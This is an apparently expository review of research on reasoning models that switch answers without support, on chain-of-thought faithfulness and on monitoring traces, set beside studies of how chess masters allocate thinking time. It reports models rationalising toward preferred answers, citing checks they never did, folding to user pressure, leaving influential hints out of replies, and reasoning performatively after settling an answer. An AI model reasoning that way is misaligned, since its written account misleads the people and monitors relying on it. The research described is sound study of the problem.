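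Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the conclusion of each reasoning trace with the reply that followed. For four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and two standard sets of mathematics problems, the conclusion and the reply differed in correctness in at most 2.6% of cases. This figure excludes switches within the trace and switches from one wrong answer to another, and it could be higher on harder questions.

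Natural cases are rare, so most evidence on how unsupported answers arise comes from experiments in which researchers edit a reasoning trace or pressure the model.

### A stated result that overrides correct steps

In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991, and it correctly got 159,973,388,714,262. They changed one digit in the result, turning 388 into 389, and gave the trace back to the model in a new prompt as its "previous thought". R1 redid the multiplication and reached the last step with the right numbers, 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082. The sum is the original product, but R1 wrote the altered one. This switch fails the test because the new answer does not follow from the calculation.

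The researchers then altered one digit in the solutions to six word problems and tried them on five models. In the cases they could score, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao always adopted the altered result, OpenAI's o1 did so about a third of the time, and o3-mini never did. When the researchers told R1 in the prompt that its previous thinking was wrong and should be ignored, it still adopted the altered result about two thirds of the time.

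Six problems is a very small sample. R1 also wrote the original traces for all five models, and a model may treat a trace in its prompt as information from the user rather than as its own unfinished reasoning.

More recent experiments found models much more resistant to changes made partway through their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) used 600 competition problems that nine open models could all solve. They interrupted each model's own trace at one of five points, made a change such as adding a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, and let the model continue eight times. In most settings, nearly every problem still had at least five correct answers out of eight. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst.

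The models often wrote down why they changed course. About 15% of the sentences in a trace normally expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. This share rose sharply after a planted error and returned to normal within about five sentences. Rewriting the trace in a more assertive style, without changing its content, cut the share to about 7% and lowered accuracy more consistently than any planted error did.

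These results don't contradict those of Cui and colleagues. One wrong digit in a 15-digit product is hard to notice without redoing the whole calculation, but after a false step in the middle of a trace, the model has many chances to run into a contradiction. The nine models date from 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently.

### Correct solutions that models discard

A model can also have a complete, correct solution in its trace and still end on a different answer. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) tested three models with 1.5, 7 and 70 billion parameters on the 2024 AIME. They cut each trace wherever the model had written "wait" or "alternatively", inserted a worked solution as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. The models often continued at length, doubting the solution or dropping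 it. The paper gives no overall rate for this.

On one geometry problem, no model reached the correct answer, 315, with any confidence. In one trace, the model accepted 315 almost 3,000 tokens after the insertion, with the explanation "given the time I have". That explanation has nothing to do with the geometry, so the reasoning does not support the switch, even though the answer is correct.

Expressing doubt about the inserted solution is reasonable, because the model has no information showing that it came from an answer key. A careful reader would also check an unfamiliar solution. The failure is rejecting the solution without finding an error in it, and the researchers don't count those cases separately.

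The models that von Recum and colleagues tested coped well when another model added a correct step to their traces. But those models could already solve all the problems, while some AIME problems were probably too hard for the three models here. A model may need to be close to solving a problem before it can recognise a solution. In one of the few successful cases, a model consistently accepted the inserted solution only after 17 lines of its own thought.

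### Arguments that suit a preferred answer

Passing the test does not prove that the stated reason caused the switch, because a model may lean towards an answer and then write an argument for it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for this using pairs of opposite questions. In one pair, the first question was whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and the second was whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the published example it reasoned correctly from the hemispheres. It also answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 attempts. In the published example for that question, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

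The full test had 4,834 pairs of questions and 15 leading models, with ten responses per question. A pair counted as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors went in the direction the model favoured on similar questions. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed the facts it cited but not its line of argument. The difference in wording might have led the model to cite different facts in some of these, but it can't explain the roughly 18% of unfaithful pairs in which the facts stayed the same and the argument changed.

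These comparisons are between separate traces, so they don't show a model changing its answer partway through one. The closest pattern to an unsupported switch is a less common one that Arcuschin and colleagues call answer flipping. The model gives the same reasoning for both questions but fails to reverse its yes-or-no answer, so one answer contradicts the reasoning before it.

Newer models can also give nearly the same reasoning for opposite answers. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, documents that contradicted facts about people and works. He found 71 cases in which a model accepted the document's claim under one prompt and rejected it under another. The two explanations had a similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.82 when the answers agreed and 0.14 for texts about unrelated questions. Only GPT-4o's reasoning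 clearly changed with its answer. However, the similarity measure may miss a decisive "not", and one of the prompts told the model to rely on its own knowledge, which is itself a reason to answer differently.

Arcuschin and colleagues also found right answers with no real support. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which didn't work. It then cited a "careful examination of the constraints" that appears nowhere in the trace and concluded that there are no solutions for any n ≥ 2. Its final answer, n = 1, is correct. When the researchers generated new responses to problems with confirmed shortcuts of this kind, 65% contained one again, so these were not random slips. In all three pairs of models they compared, the reasoning model took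 fewer shortcuts than the ordinary model from the same developer.

### When the reply differs from the trace

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) replaced the conclusion of a reasoning trace and checked whether the reply followed the new one. Some new conclusions were bare assertions, along the lines of "but after considering all this, the correct answer is B". Others came with a plausible argument written by GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how often the reply matched the new conclusion on the GPQA science questions and on a set of simpler factual questions from the MMLU test. The first two models in the table learned from R1's outputs.

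| Model | GPQA, bare assertion | GPQA, with argument | MMLU, bare assertion | MMLU, with argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill 8B | 41% | 27% | 75% | 30% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 17% | 43% | 74% | 90% |
| QwQ-32B | 17% | 21% | 10% | 12% |

Xiong and colleagues count every mismatch between the end of the trace and the reply as unfaithful, since a monitor that read only the end would predict the wrong reply. But a new conclusion asserted without an argument is itself an unjustified late switch, and a good reasoner should ignore it. The 32-billion-parameter R1 model roughly met this standard, following the new conclusion more often when it came with an argument. QwQ mostly ignored the new conclusion, with or without an argument.

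The reply can also contain reasoning. For most of the models, about 30% of the answers on GPQA changed when the model had to answer immediately instead of writing an explanation first. In one example, the trace ended on B and the immediate answer was B, but the model reached A when it wrote an explanation first. A search for the reason behind a switch therefore includes the text of the reply up to the new answer.

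Mismatches are also common when a user pushes back. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked a model a question and then challenged its answer eight times without evidence, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or suggesting a wrong answer. In one exchange, Qwen3-32B concluded in its reasoning trace that the answer was still C, but replied D.

On a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B changed from a right reply to a wrong one in 67 cases. In about half of them, the trace at the first wrong reply still concluded with the right answer. With thinking switched off, the share was only 13%, so Li and colleagues conclude that the reasoning creates the gap between conclusion and reply. But thinking also reduced the share of questions on which the model gave in from 30.1% to 12.0%. If these percentages cover the same questions, thinking mainly prevented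 other kinds of flips, which fell from about 26% to 6%, while cases with a correct conclusion and a wrong reply rose only from about 4% to 6%.

GPT-OSS-20B had a similar share, 53%, on a second set of questions, but that set produced only 17 flips. Gemma 4's share was about 20%, from 30 flips across both sets. It reasoned within its reply because the researchers had switched off its separate trace. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. The model that judged each trace was given at most 6,000 characters, so it could have missed a change near the end of a long one. A second judge agreed on 86 of 100 mismatches but found no clear conclusion in 13.

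Li and colleagues also measured the probabilities of the answer letters right after the trace. In 84% of the mismatches, the correct letter was the most probable. The researchers suggest that something then overrides it, perhaps attention to the user's wrong suggestion. Random sampling may be a simpler explanation for some cases, since it occasionally picks an improbable letter and the researchers looked only at wrong replies.

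### Running out of tokens

If a trace reaches its token limit and the software adds the end-of-thinking marker, the model has to answer from unfinished reasoning. The result could resemble Kotov syndrome, in which a chess player analyzes a position at length without reaching a conclusion, then suddenly plays a move they have hardly examined. No experiment seems to have measured how often a token limit causes an unjustified switch.

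The closest evidence comes from *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), which classifies 697 traces with wrong answers on a task where the answer is a whole number. In 434 of them, the visible reasoning does not lead to the number in the reply. Some of these traces describe a procedure without doing any arithmetic, some break off, and some only confirm a number that appeared before any counting. On the harder items, traces with a wrong number had a median length of about 2,700 tokens, while traces that gave no number had a median of about 6,400 and nearly all hit the token limit. Running out of tokens in this test therefore usually meant no answer, and it probably doesn't explain most of the unsupported numbers. Some providers show only a summary of the trace, however, so a few of these numbers may have derivations that readers can't see.

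The limit probably matters most when the model has not yet settled on a candidate answer. The traces that Kang and colleagues cut short almost always led to the answer already written in them. The phrase "given the time I have" in the AIME trace is poor evidence of a budget effect, since the researchers had added no instruction about time.

### Calculations that never reach the page

A switch can look abrupt because the model did the relevant work without writing it down. Phan and colleagues inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into reasoning traces on school mathematics problems and let the models continue. On the easier of two problem sets, three R1-family models corrected the error in the trace in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55 to 78% of cases, the trace carried the error through to a wrong conclusion, but the reply was correct. In one example, the trace concluded $20 and the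 reply gave the correct $18. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in the trace more often, but it also gave a correct reply after a wrong trace in 20% of cases on the easier set and 11% on the harder one.

The models might have remembered the answers or solved the problems again in the reply. The pattern persisted on newly written problems, which is evidence against memory. It also persisted when the researchers hid the question, so solving the problem again can't explain all of it. But a reply can include new calculations, as Xiong and colleagues found. The models may write out some of these repairs in the reply without mentioning the earlier mistake, and such a switch would pass the test.

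In the unedited traces, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong conclusion 17.5% of the time on the easier set, and the reply corrected about one in nine of these. The reply changed fewer than one in a hundred of the right conclusions to wrong ones. Random slips would rarely correct a wrong conclusion, because most numbers are wrong answers. This suggests that some unexplained switches reflect real calculation, although the counts are small and a program that misread the end of a trace would produce the same pattern.

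Probe studies also find decisions that the text has not yet stated, and *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that most mismatches between trace and internal state come after the model has committed to an answer. Unwritten work is more plausible when a switch needs only a simple step. A model can probably redo 3 + 4 or recall a fact while producing a single token, but it is much less likely to multiply two long numbers that way. The reason for a switch may also be in the trace, where someone who sees only the reply would miss it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases where a misleading hint influenced an open model. In 55.4% of them, the trace acknowledged the hint but the reply left it out.

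## How human experts divide their thinking time

People can also think about a problem for a long time and then choose something they have barely considered. The best records of this come from chess, because tournament games are timed and a computer can grade each move.

### Kotov syndrome

The Soviet grandmaster Alexander Kotov described the problem in *Think Like a Grandmaster* (1971). In Chess.com's version, *Kotov Syndrome*, a player in a complicated position has two promising moves. The player analyses the first, dislikes where it leads, turns to the second, dislikes that too, and keeps switching between them. Finally, tired or short of time, the player picks a third move without calculating what follows from it, and it may lose the game.

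Mackenzie (2020), in *Long Think, Wrong Think*, gives an example with only two moves, from a ten-minute game against a computer. He spent two minutes on an obvious queen move, worried that it would leave his king stuck in the centre. He then played a different queen move after about five seconds' thought, and the computer checkmated him five moves later. According to the computer's analysis, his worry about the first move was unfounded.

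Kotov's remedy is a strict procedure:

1. List the candidate moves, meaning the ones that look promising.
2. Analyse each candidate, with the variations that follow from it, once only.
3. Compare the positions at the ends of these variations and choose the best.

The second step has attracted a lot of criticism. Lichess' *Candidate Moves* names the grandmaster John Nunn among the critics, and a Chess.com reviewer doubts in *"Think Like a Grandmaster" by Alexander Kotov* that most top players work so rigidly. The rule is also hard to follow, because a player who examines each move only once has to decide in advance how deeply to look, and the right depth depends on what the other moves turn out to be worth.

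### Going back in order to go deeper

The best evidence on how masters actually work predates Kotov's book. It comes from *Thought and Choice in Chess*, by the Dutch psychologist and chess player Adriaan de Groot (1978). Between 1938 and 1943, he showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move as they would in a tournament. His participants ranged from ordinary club players to two world champions.

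In one of these positions, the grandmaster Savielly Tartakower examined four moves in this order:

> pawn, knight, rook, queen (twice), rook, queen, rook, pawn (twice), rook (three times), pawn (twice), rook, pawn

Each piece here stands for one particular move, and he played the pawn move. The sequence contains 11 changes from one move to another, and he came back to the pawn move three times after leaving it. As the answer trajectory of a language model, this would look like severe oscillation. (The two aren't quite comparable, because the sequence lists the moves Tartakower examined, which may differ from the ones he would have played if someone had stopped him.)

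More than half of the transcripts in de Groot's main series contain at least one return of this kind, where the player considered another move in between. Weaker players did not return more often than strong ones, so he rejects the idea that returning comes from indecision or a weak memory. Strong players who made a serious effort on a hard problem nearly always went back to some move.

De Groot calls the method progressive deepening, and divides the longer transcripts into four phases. In the first, the player gets an overview of the position. In the second, the player tries out a few sample variations, and in the third examines the remaining moves much more thoroughly. In the last, the player looks for proof that the favourite move is better than the rest. One master considered the same rook move in all four phases. The master also looked briefly at two other moves in the second phase,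 then analysed them several moves deep in the third.

Putting a move aside temporarily saves effort. Early on, a player needs little evidence to do this, because they can return to the move later. If another move wins outright, the player never has to analyse the first one deeply. If none does, the player goes back to the first move and demands stronger evidence before dropping it again. Kotov's rule would require the player to analyse every candidate deeply anyway.

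Returning to a move was usually worthwhile because the player had found an error in the earlier calculation, had seen that the alternatives were worse than expected, or had a new idea for repairing the move. De Groot found that such returns generally produced new variations or evaluations. But one master, in despair over a difficult position, practically began to repeat himself, and de Groot thinks fatigue can have the same effect in real games.

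He also describes a sound reason to choose a third move after barely examining it. If a player has three ways to meet a threat and finds that the first two lose, the third is forced, and analysing it further can't change the choice. This only works if there are no other defences and the first two really do lose. Kotov's player merely dislikes the first two moves, which is little evidence about whether the third is good.

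### Masters and amateurs on the same position

In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) gave one of de Groot's positions to 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four skill levels, with a limit of 30 minutes. He counted a return to a first move as immediate if the player analysed that move twice in a row, and as delayed if the player analysed another first move in between. Depth is measured in plies (one ply is a move by one side).

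| Level | Quality of chosen move (0 to 5) | Minutes | First moves considered | Average depth | Immediate returns | Delayed returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masters | 4.6 | 11.3 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Experts | 3.3 | 14.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Class A | 2.3 | 18.5 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Class B | 2.5 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Masters and class A players, who are decent amateurs, each returned to a move about six times on average. But the masters mostly re-examined the move they had just considered, while the class A players jumped between moves, which gives Kotov some support.

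The evidence is not very strong, though, because the differences in the average number of returns could be due to chance. Gobet found reliable differences only when he compared the move each player re-examined most. De Groot's own players also showed a different pattern on this position, where five grandmasters averaged 0.8 delayed returns and two masters averaged 4.5. I doubt we can infer much about skill from the number of returns without knowing what the player does with them.

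In one of Gobet's transcripts, returning to an earlier idea didn't help. An Expert considered advancing a pawn, spent several minutes on other moves, and then came back to the advance. He found a good reply for his opponent that he had missed the first time, analysed it, and still played the advance, which scored 1 out of 5.

Across all 48 players, those who analyzed more deeply tended to choose better moves, and those who took longer in total tended to choose worse ones. Together with the number of repeated looks, these two measures explained 35% of the variation in move quality. *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011) also reports that grandmasters and international masters search faster than weaker players, but its other results support de Groot's main conclusions.

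### Planning depth without thinking aloud

Researchers can also use people's moves to estimate how far ahead they look. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, trying to get four in a row. They fitted a computer model to each player's choices. The model builds a tree of possible continuations, scores positions by the patterns of pieces in them, drops unpromising branches and overlooks some patterns at random. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play in the fitted model's tree.

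In games between people, the model predicted 41% of moves exactly. It also predicted, less precisely, how long players took and where they looked. This is some evidence that people search in broadly the same way as the model.

In the main experiment, 30 people played five sessions against computer opponents. With each session, their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move, and the estimated share of patterns they overlooked fell by 1.2 percentage points. They gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The researchers attribute 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The players also got faster, so the extra depth didn't come from thinking for longer. Data from 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game showed the same two trends.

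Another 30 people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time they planned further ahead but did not play better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns at the longer limits, which cancelled out the benefit. This shows that people, like AI models, can think more without getting better answers, though it is one experiment with short limits, and studies of chess generally find that more time improves play.

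The estimated depths of four to six moves are less trustworthy than the trends, partly because the fitted model stops searching at random times. It often continues after its choice has settled, whereas people seem to stop more sensibly. When van Opheusden and colleagues made the model stop once its choice was unlikely to change, the estimates were lower, but they still rose as players gained experience.

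### When more thinking is worth its cost

In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each piece of thinking as a decision in its own right, with a benefit and a cost. The value of computation is

> the expected value of the best option after thinking − the value of the best option now − the cost of thinking

Suppose a chess player rates move A at 0.60 and move B at 0.58, where 1 is a certain win and 0 a certain loss. Analysing B will change its rating to 0.68 or 0.48, with equal probability. In the first case the player switches to B and gets 0.68. In the second the player stays with A and gets 0.60. The expected value after thinking is

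> 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.64

That is 0.04 more than the 0.60 available now. The analysis is worthwhile if the time it takes loses the player less than 0.04, for example through worse moves later in the game.

Suppose the analysis can change the estimate for B by only 0.01, to 0.59 or 0.57. The player will choose A either way, so the gain is zero. In general, if the analysis raises or lowers the estimate for B by s with equal probability, the gain is (s − 0.02)/2 when s is more than 0.02, and zero otherwise. So when two options look almost equal, more thought is worthwhile only if it could put the second ahead by a useful margin.

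The same calculation shows the player's mistake in Kotov's story. Suppose the player has analysed A and B thoroughly and rates them at 0.45 and 0.44. A third move, C, gets a rough 0.46, but proper analysis would show that it is worth either 0.70 or 0.22, with equal probability. Analysing A or B again gains nothing if the result will be the same. Analysing C has an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.45 − 0.46, or about 0.12, because the player can still choose A if C turns out to be bad. The player therefore wastes time on A and B that should go to C.

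A rule based only on the value of the next step can stop too early. If each of two successive steps moves B up or down by 0.015, one step can raise it only to 0.595, which is still below A. But two steps raise it to 0.61 a quarter of the time, for an expected gain of 0.0025. Working out the value of every possible sequence of steps would take a lot of thinking, so any practical rule has to be approximate.

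The definition also assumes that the thinker's ratings of the options are right on average. If they are, more thinking can't lower the expected value of the choice, leaving aside the time and effort it takes, because the player can always keep the old option. A particular analysis can still mislead, but someone who regularly gives up better answers for worse ones has faulty ratings. Faulty ratings can also cause harmful overthinking in models, even when tokens are free.

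### Do chess players spend time where it helps?

In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) used more than 12 million online games to study how players divide their thinking time. For each position, they had the chess program Stockfish choose one move after a very shallow search and another after a deep one. As *Science of Chess* explains, the deep search then scored both moves, and the difference between the scores was the estimated benefit of thinking. If both searches chose the same move, the estimated benefit was zero, even in a complicated position.

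Players took longer over positions where the estimated benefit of thinking longer was greater, and this relationship was stronger in better players. The adjustment seems to have been modest. In a plot for ten-minute games, average times vary by only a few seconds, around about 15 seconds per move. Russek and colleagues don't claim that players calculate the benefit of thinking longer, since simple habits could produce much the same behaviour.

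Weak players may be right to adjust their thinking time less than strong players do. They may be unable to find the move that a deep search finds, so thinking longer in that position may help them little. The researchers accounted for part of this problem by estimating the benefit from what the player could know at the time, and the relationship got stronger.

Even when players spend their time in the right positions, their longest thoughts don't necessarily lead to their best moves. Neuroscience News' *Thinking Longer Leads to Worse Decisions* describes a study of professional tournament games. Among positions that a computer judged equally difficult, the moves that took longer were worse on average. But the headline overstates the finding. Silicon Canals, in what seems to be an account of the same study, reports that players with a larger overall time allowance made better moves. Players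 also choose when to stop, and they keep looking when they don't quickly see a good move, so long thoughts are often a sign of trouble. Comparing model traces with and without a change of approach has the same weakness, because the change may be a sign of trouble rather than its cause.

A long think also leaves less time for later moves. *Long Think. Wrong Think*, by CoachJKane, describes a game from the 2026 Candidates Tournament in which Hikaru Nakamura spent almost 68 minutes on one move against Javokhir Sindarov. By move 20 he had 16 minutes left, and he took 27 seconds over the move that lost him his last real chance. The long think probably contributed to that hasty move, but this isn't Kotov syndrome because the hasty move came several moves later.

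The same article discusses positions where a player must choose which of two rooks to move to a square. Garry Kasparov spent two paragraphs praising the choice of rook in one well-known game, but modern programs find only a minimal difference. CoachJKane thinks ten minutes would be wasted on such a decision, which is a practical example of the 0.01 change.

### Changing approach and changing answers

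Unlike chess players, who choose from a short list of legal moves, mathematicians have to find their own approaches. In the 1980s, the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld recorded people working on unfamiliar problems and drew timelines showing when they were reading, analysing, exploring, planning, carrying out a plan or checking. In a typical student timeline, the students read the problem, quickly picked an approach and spent the rest of their 20 minutes on it. About 60% of the more than one hundred attempts he recorded went this way. A mathematician working on a hard geometry problem spent more than half of his time making sense of it. He had plenty of bad ideas, but he kept checking his progress and dropped them.

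The students changed direction too rarely, which is roughly the opposite of underthinking. The mathematician changed direction more often, but he first judged whether his current approach was making progress. One expert is only an illustration, but the example suggests that switching more or less often is not a good goal in itself, and that a model needs some way to tell a failing approach from an unfinished one.

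People also change their minds when they appear to have learned nothing new. In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) showed people a cloud of moving dots and had them move a handle left or right to show which way most were moving. The dots vanished as soon as the hand started to move. In a small share of trials, people started towards one side and then switched to the other, and these changes corrected more errors than they introduced. The researchers proposed that the brain takes a moment to process what the eyes have seen, so people make their first decision before they have processed all the evidence.

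Such a switch looks unjustified to an observer, although it rests on real evidence. The same may be true when a model switches answers after it seems to have done a small calculation without writing it down. But decisions about moving dots take around a second, so they are a poor guide to arguments that run for pages.

*Counterfactual Thinking and the First Instinct Fallacy* (Kruger, Wirtz and Miller, 2005) examined erased answers on the multiple-choice exams of 1,561 psychology students. Of 3,291 changes, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong and 23% from one wrong answer to another. Yet students tend to believe they should stick with their first answer.

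The students' ratio of repairs to losses, about two to one, is close to the one d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found when they made a small model reconsider its mathematics answers. But the students changed only the answers they had some reason to doubt, while the researchers prompted the model to reconsider every answer. Students who reconsidered every answer might do worse than two to one.

### Experts and models compared

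The most direct comparison of human and model effort looks at totals. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda et al., 2025) compared the length of reasoning traces with human response times on seven kinds of reasoning task. Both the problems and the kinds of task that took people longer tended to produce longer traces. This shows that models and people find similar things hard, but not that they divide their effort similarly within a problem, since a model could write ten times as much as it needs on every question and still match the human pattern.

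Within a problem, human experts and models differ most clearly in why they return to an earlier choice. De Groot's players usually went back to a move because the alternatives had disappointed them or because they had a new idea. Models sometimes return for these reasons too, but much of their re-checking is of answers that nothing in the trace has called into question. Either low confidence or a conflicting first guess can prompt this re-checking, as the experiments on oscillation suggest, but neither gives the model a new way to check the answer.

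Time limits also work differently for tournament players and models. A player can save time on one move and use it on another, and loses the game if it runs out. A model typically gets a separate allowance for each question, and if its reward ignores length, there is no penalty for using the whole allowance. Part of what looks like poor judgement in models may therefore be a reasonable response to the way developers reward them. But a check that repeats the same calculation and could not change the answer is still poor judgement.

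Players also have to remember which branches they have already refuted. Gobet (2018), in *Errare humanum est*, describes errors in which a captured piece stays on the board in the player's imagination, and the player prepares a defence against a bishop that is no longer there. In long calculations, de Groot's players often returned to the starting position and went through the first moves again, which helped them keep their place. A model doesn't need to do this, because the whole trace remains part of its input. R1 still went over the seating problem again and again, even though all its earlier counts were in the trace.

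Remembering every refuted branch would not always help a chess player, because the position changes during a game. Against Boris Spassky in 1983, Gobet spent several moves considering a pawn sacrifice that never quite worked, then gave up on it just when it would have won. A mathematics problem does not change, so a valid refutation stays valid, and a model has less reason than a chess player to retry a refuted approach.

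Knowing when to stop searching depends largely on being able to judge what one has found. In Gobet's experiment with the Swiss players, a class A player searched the deepest line, at 23 plies. Gobet thinks this player kept going because he couldn't evaluate the positions along the way, and stopped only when he reached an endgame simple enough to judge. A master can often evaluate a position much earlier and so needs less search. R1 could not fit the length of its traces to the problem, and seems to lack a comparable skill. Human experts are far from perfect at this too, and Gobet notes that many players get into time trouble because they look for the best move when a good one would do.

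Kotov recommended a final check before moving, which he took from the Soviet master Benjamin Blumenfeld. After choosing a move, the player writes it down, looks away, and then spends about a minute looking at the board as a beginner would, asking whether the queen is attacked or the king is directly threatened. The rules no longer allow players to write a move down before playing it, but the rest of the method still works. Because this check differs from the analysis before it, it can catch errors that repeating the analysis would miss. Many checks in model traces are too similar to the reasoning before them to have this advantage.

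### What players leave out when they think aloud

These comparisons rely on spoken reports that have large gaps. De Groot expected players to check their results all the time, but he found barely ten statements about such small operations in 43 transcripts. No player ever said they intended to picture a position, although all of them must have done so constantly. He also suspected that players rationalise somewhat just before they decide. A third move that seems to come from nowhere may therefore have had more thought behind it than the player reported. Mackenzie's five seconds are also his own estimate, made after a painful loss.

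A model's reasoning trace differs from a player's spoken report because the trace is part of the computation itself. De Groot's players were describing thoughts they would mostly have had anyway. Speech is also slow, so a player may leave out a repeated check that a model writes out in full. This alone could make models look more repetitive than people.

Researchers could reduce the difference by testing players more as they test models. They could stop a player at random moments, ask for an immediate move, and compare the sequence of moves with what the player had been saying. De Groot's transcripts don't allow this comparison because they record which move Tartakower was examining at each point, but not which one he would have played.

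## What back-and-forth shows about the faithfulness of traces

A reasoning trace can help to produce an answer and still give a misleading picture of how the model reached it. When researchers call a trace faithful, they may mean any of three things:

- The trace causes the answer. If the text had been different, the answer could have been different too.
- The trace reports the model's confidence. The text is hesitant when the model is unsure and firm when it is sure.
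- The trace mentions every influence on the answer.

A trace can easily have some of these properties without the others. If a model recognises the plank problem and would answer 3 without a trace, its trace may be correct in every line and match the model's confidence without having caused the answer. If a user remarks that most people answer 4, the remark may make the model count the cuts twice more before it answers 3. The trace may then accurately reflect the model's doubt, but if it never mentions the remark, it leaves out the reason for that doubt.

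Back-and-forth is mainly evidence about the model's confidence. If a model writes a page of hesitation between 3 and 4 while its internal state favours 3 throughout, the page misrepresents the model's confidence. To find out whether the page affected the answer, researchers have to change the page and check whether the answer changes. Hesitation can't show that a trace is complete, but hesitation with no visible cause may suggest that something is missing.

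### Answers that the text does not yet reveal

At each point in a trace, Boppana and colleagues predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS using the probes, forced answers and second-model reader described earlier. The reader, which they call a monitor, was given only the question and the text so far. They call reasoning performative when the model is already strongly confident of its answer but the text still reads as if it were deliberating.

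The questions came from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and GPQA, a harder science test, both with four options per question. The researchers trained their probes on MMLU traces and applied them unchanged to GPQA. For R1, the best probe predicted the final answer 88% of the time on new MMLU traces, averaged over all positions, and 68% of the time on GPQA.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA, all three improved gradually. To put a number on this, Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the trace, took the difference between the slopes of two curves in every 5% of the trace, and averaged the differences. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 97% and the monitor's from 40% to 95%. The monitor gains 43 points more, so the performativity score is about 0.43.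 These are the measured scores:

| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's text and internal state moved together on the hard questions. GPT-OSS's score on GPQA is still about half its score on MMLU, so the contrast between easy and hard questions is much clearer for R1 than for GPT-OSS.

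A score near zero means that the probe's and the monitor's accuracies rose at the same rate, not that the text reveals everything. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would also score zero. At the beginning of R1's GPQA traces, at least one of the probe and the forced answer was right about 60% of the time, compared with 44% for two independent random guesses. Some answers were therefore available early even on GPQA.

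The scores on MMLU are high partly because the monitor could name an option only if the text clearly favoured it, and discussing an option didn't count. With a looser rule, the monitor would have named the answer sooner, but it might also have solved easy questions itself instead of relying on the text.

In one example of performative reasoning, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe was over 90% confident of option B before the reasoning began. In the trace, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

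If the text after such a point adds nothing, stopping there should reduce accuracy very little. When the researchers ended R1's MMLU traces once the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens. The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, presumably at other thresholds. Keeping 97% of the accuracy means that a model that normally scored 90% would score about 87%, so the later text still improved the answer in a few traces.

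One such case is R1's answer to a question about what a certain `print` command produces in Python 3. The probe favored option B, which fits the older Python 2, and reached 90% after R1 had gone through the options. At the 38th step, R1 compared the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. A rule that stopped the reasoning at 90% would have missed this correction.

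Whether a question is easy depends on the model. On MMLU, the answers of the smaller models in the R1 family became predictable only later, and the gap between probe and monitor in the first half of the trace was also smaller. A stronger model should therefore produce more performative text on the same test.

### More hesitation when the model is less sure

A model that already has its answer might still write "wait" and "let me reconsider" as often as one that doesn't. To check, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark three kinds of turn in R1's MMLU traces: corrections of earlier reasoning, sudden realisations, and reconsiderations. They classed 215 of the 522 traces as highly confident, meaning that the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that.

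The highly confident traces had 0.020 turns per step (a step is a paragraph), and the others had 0.045. The pattern was the same in GPT-OSS, with 0.053 for the highly confident traces and 0.096 for the others. Most of the turns in both models were reconsiderations.

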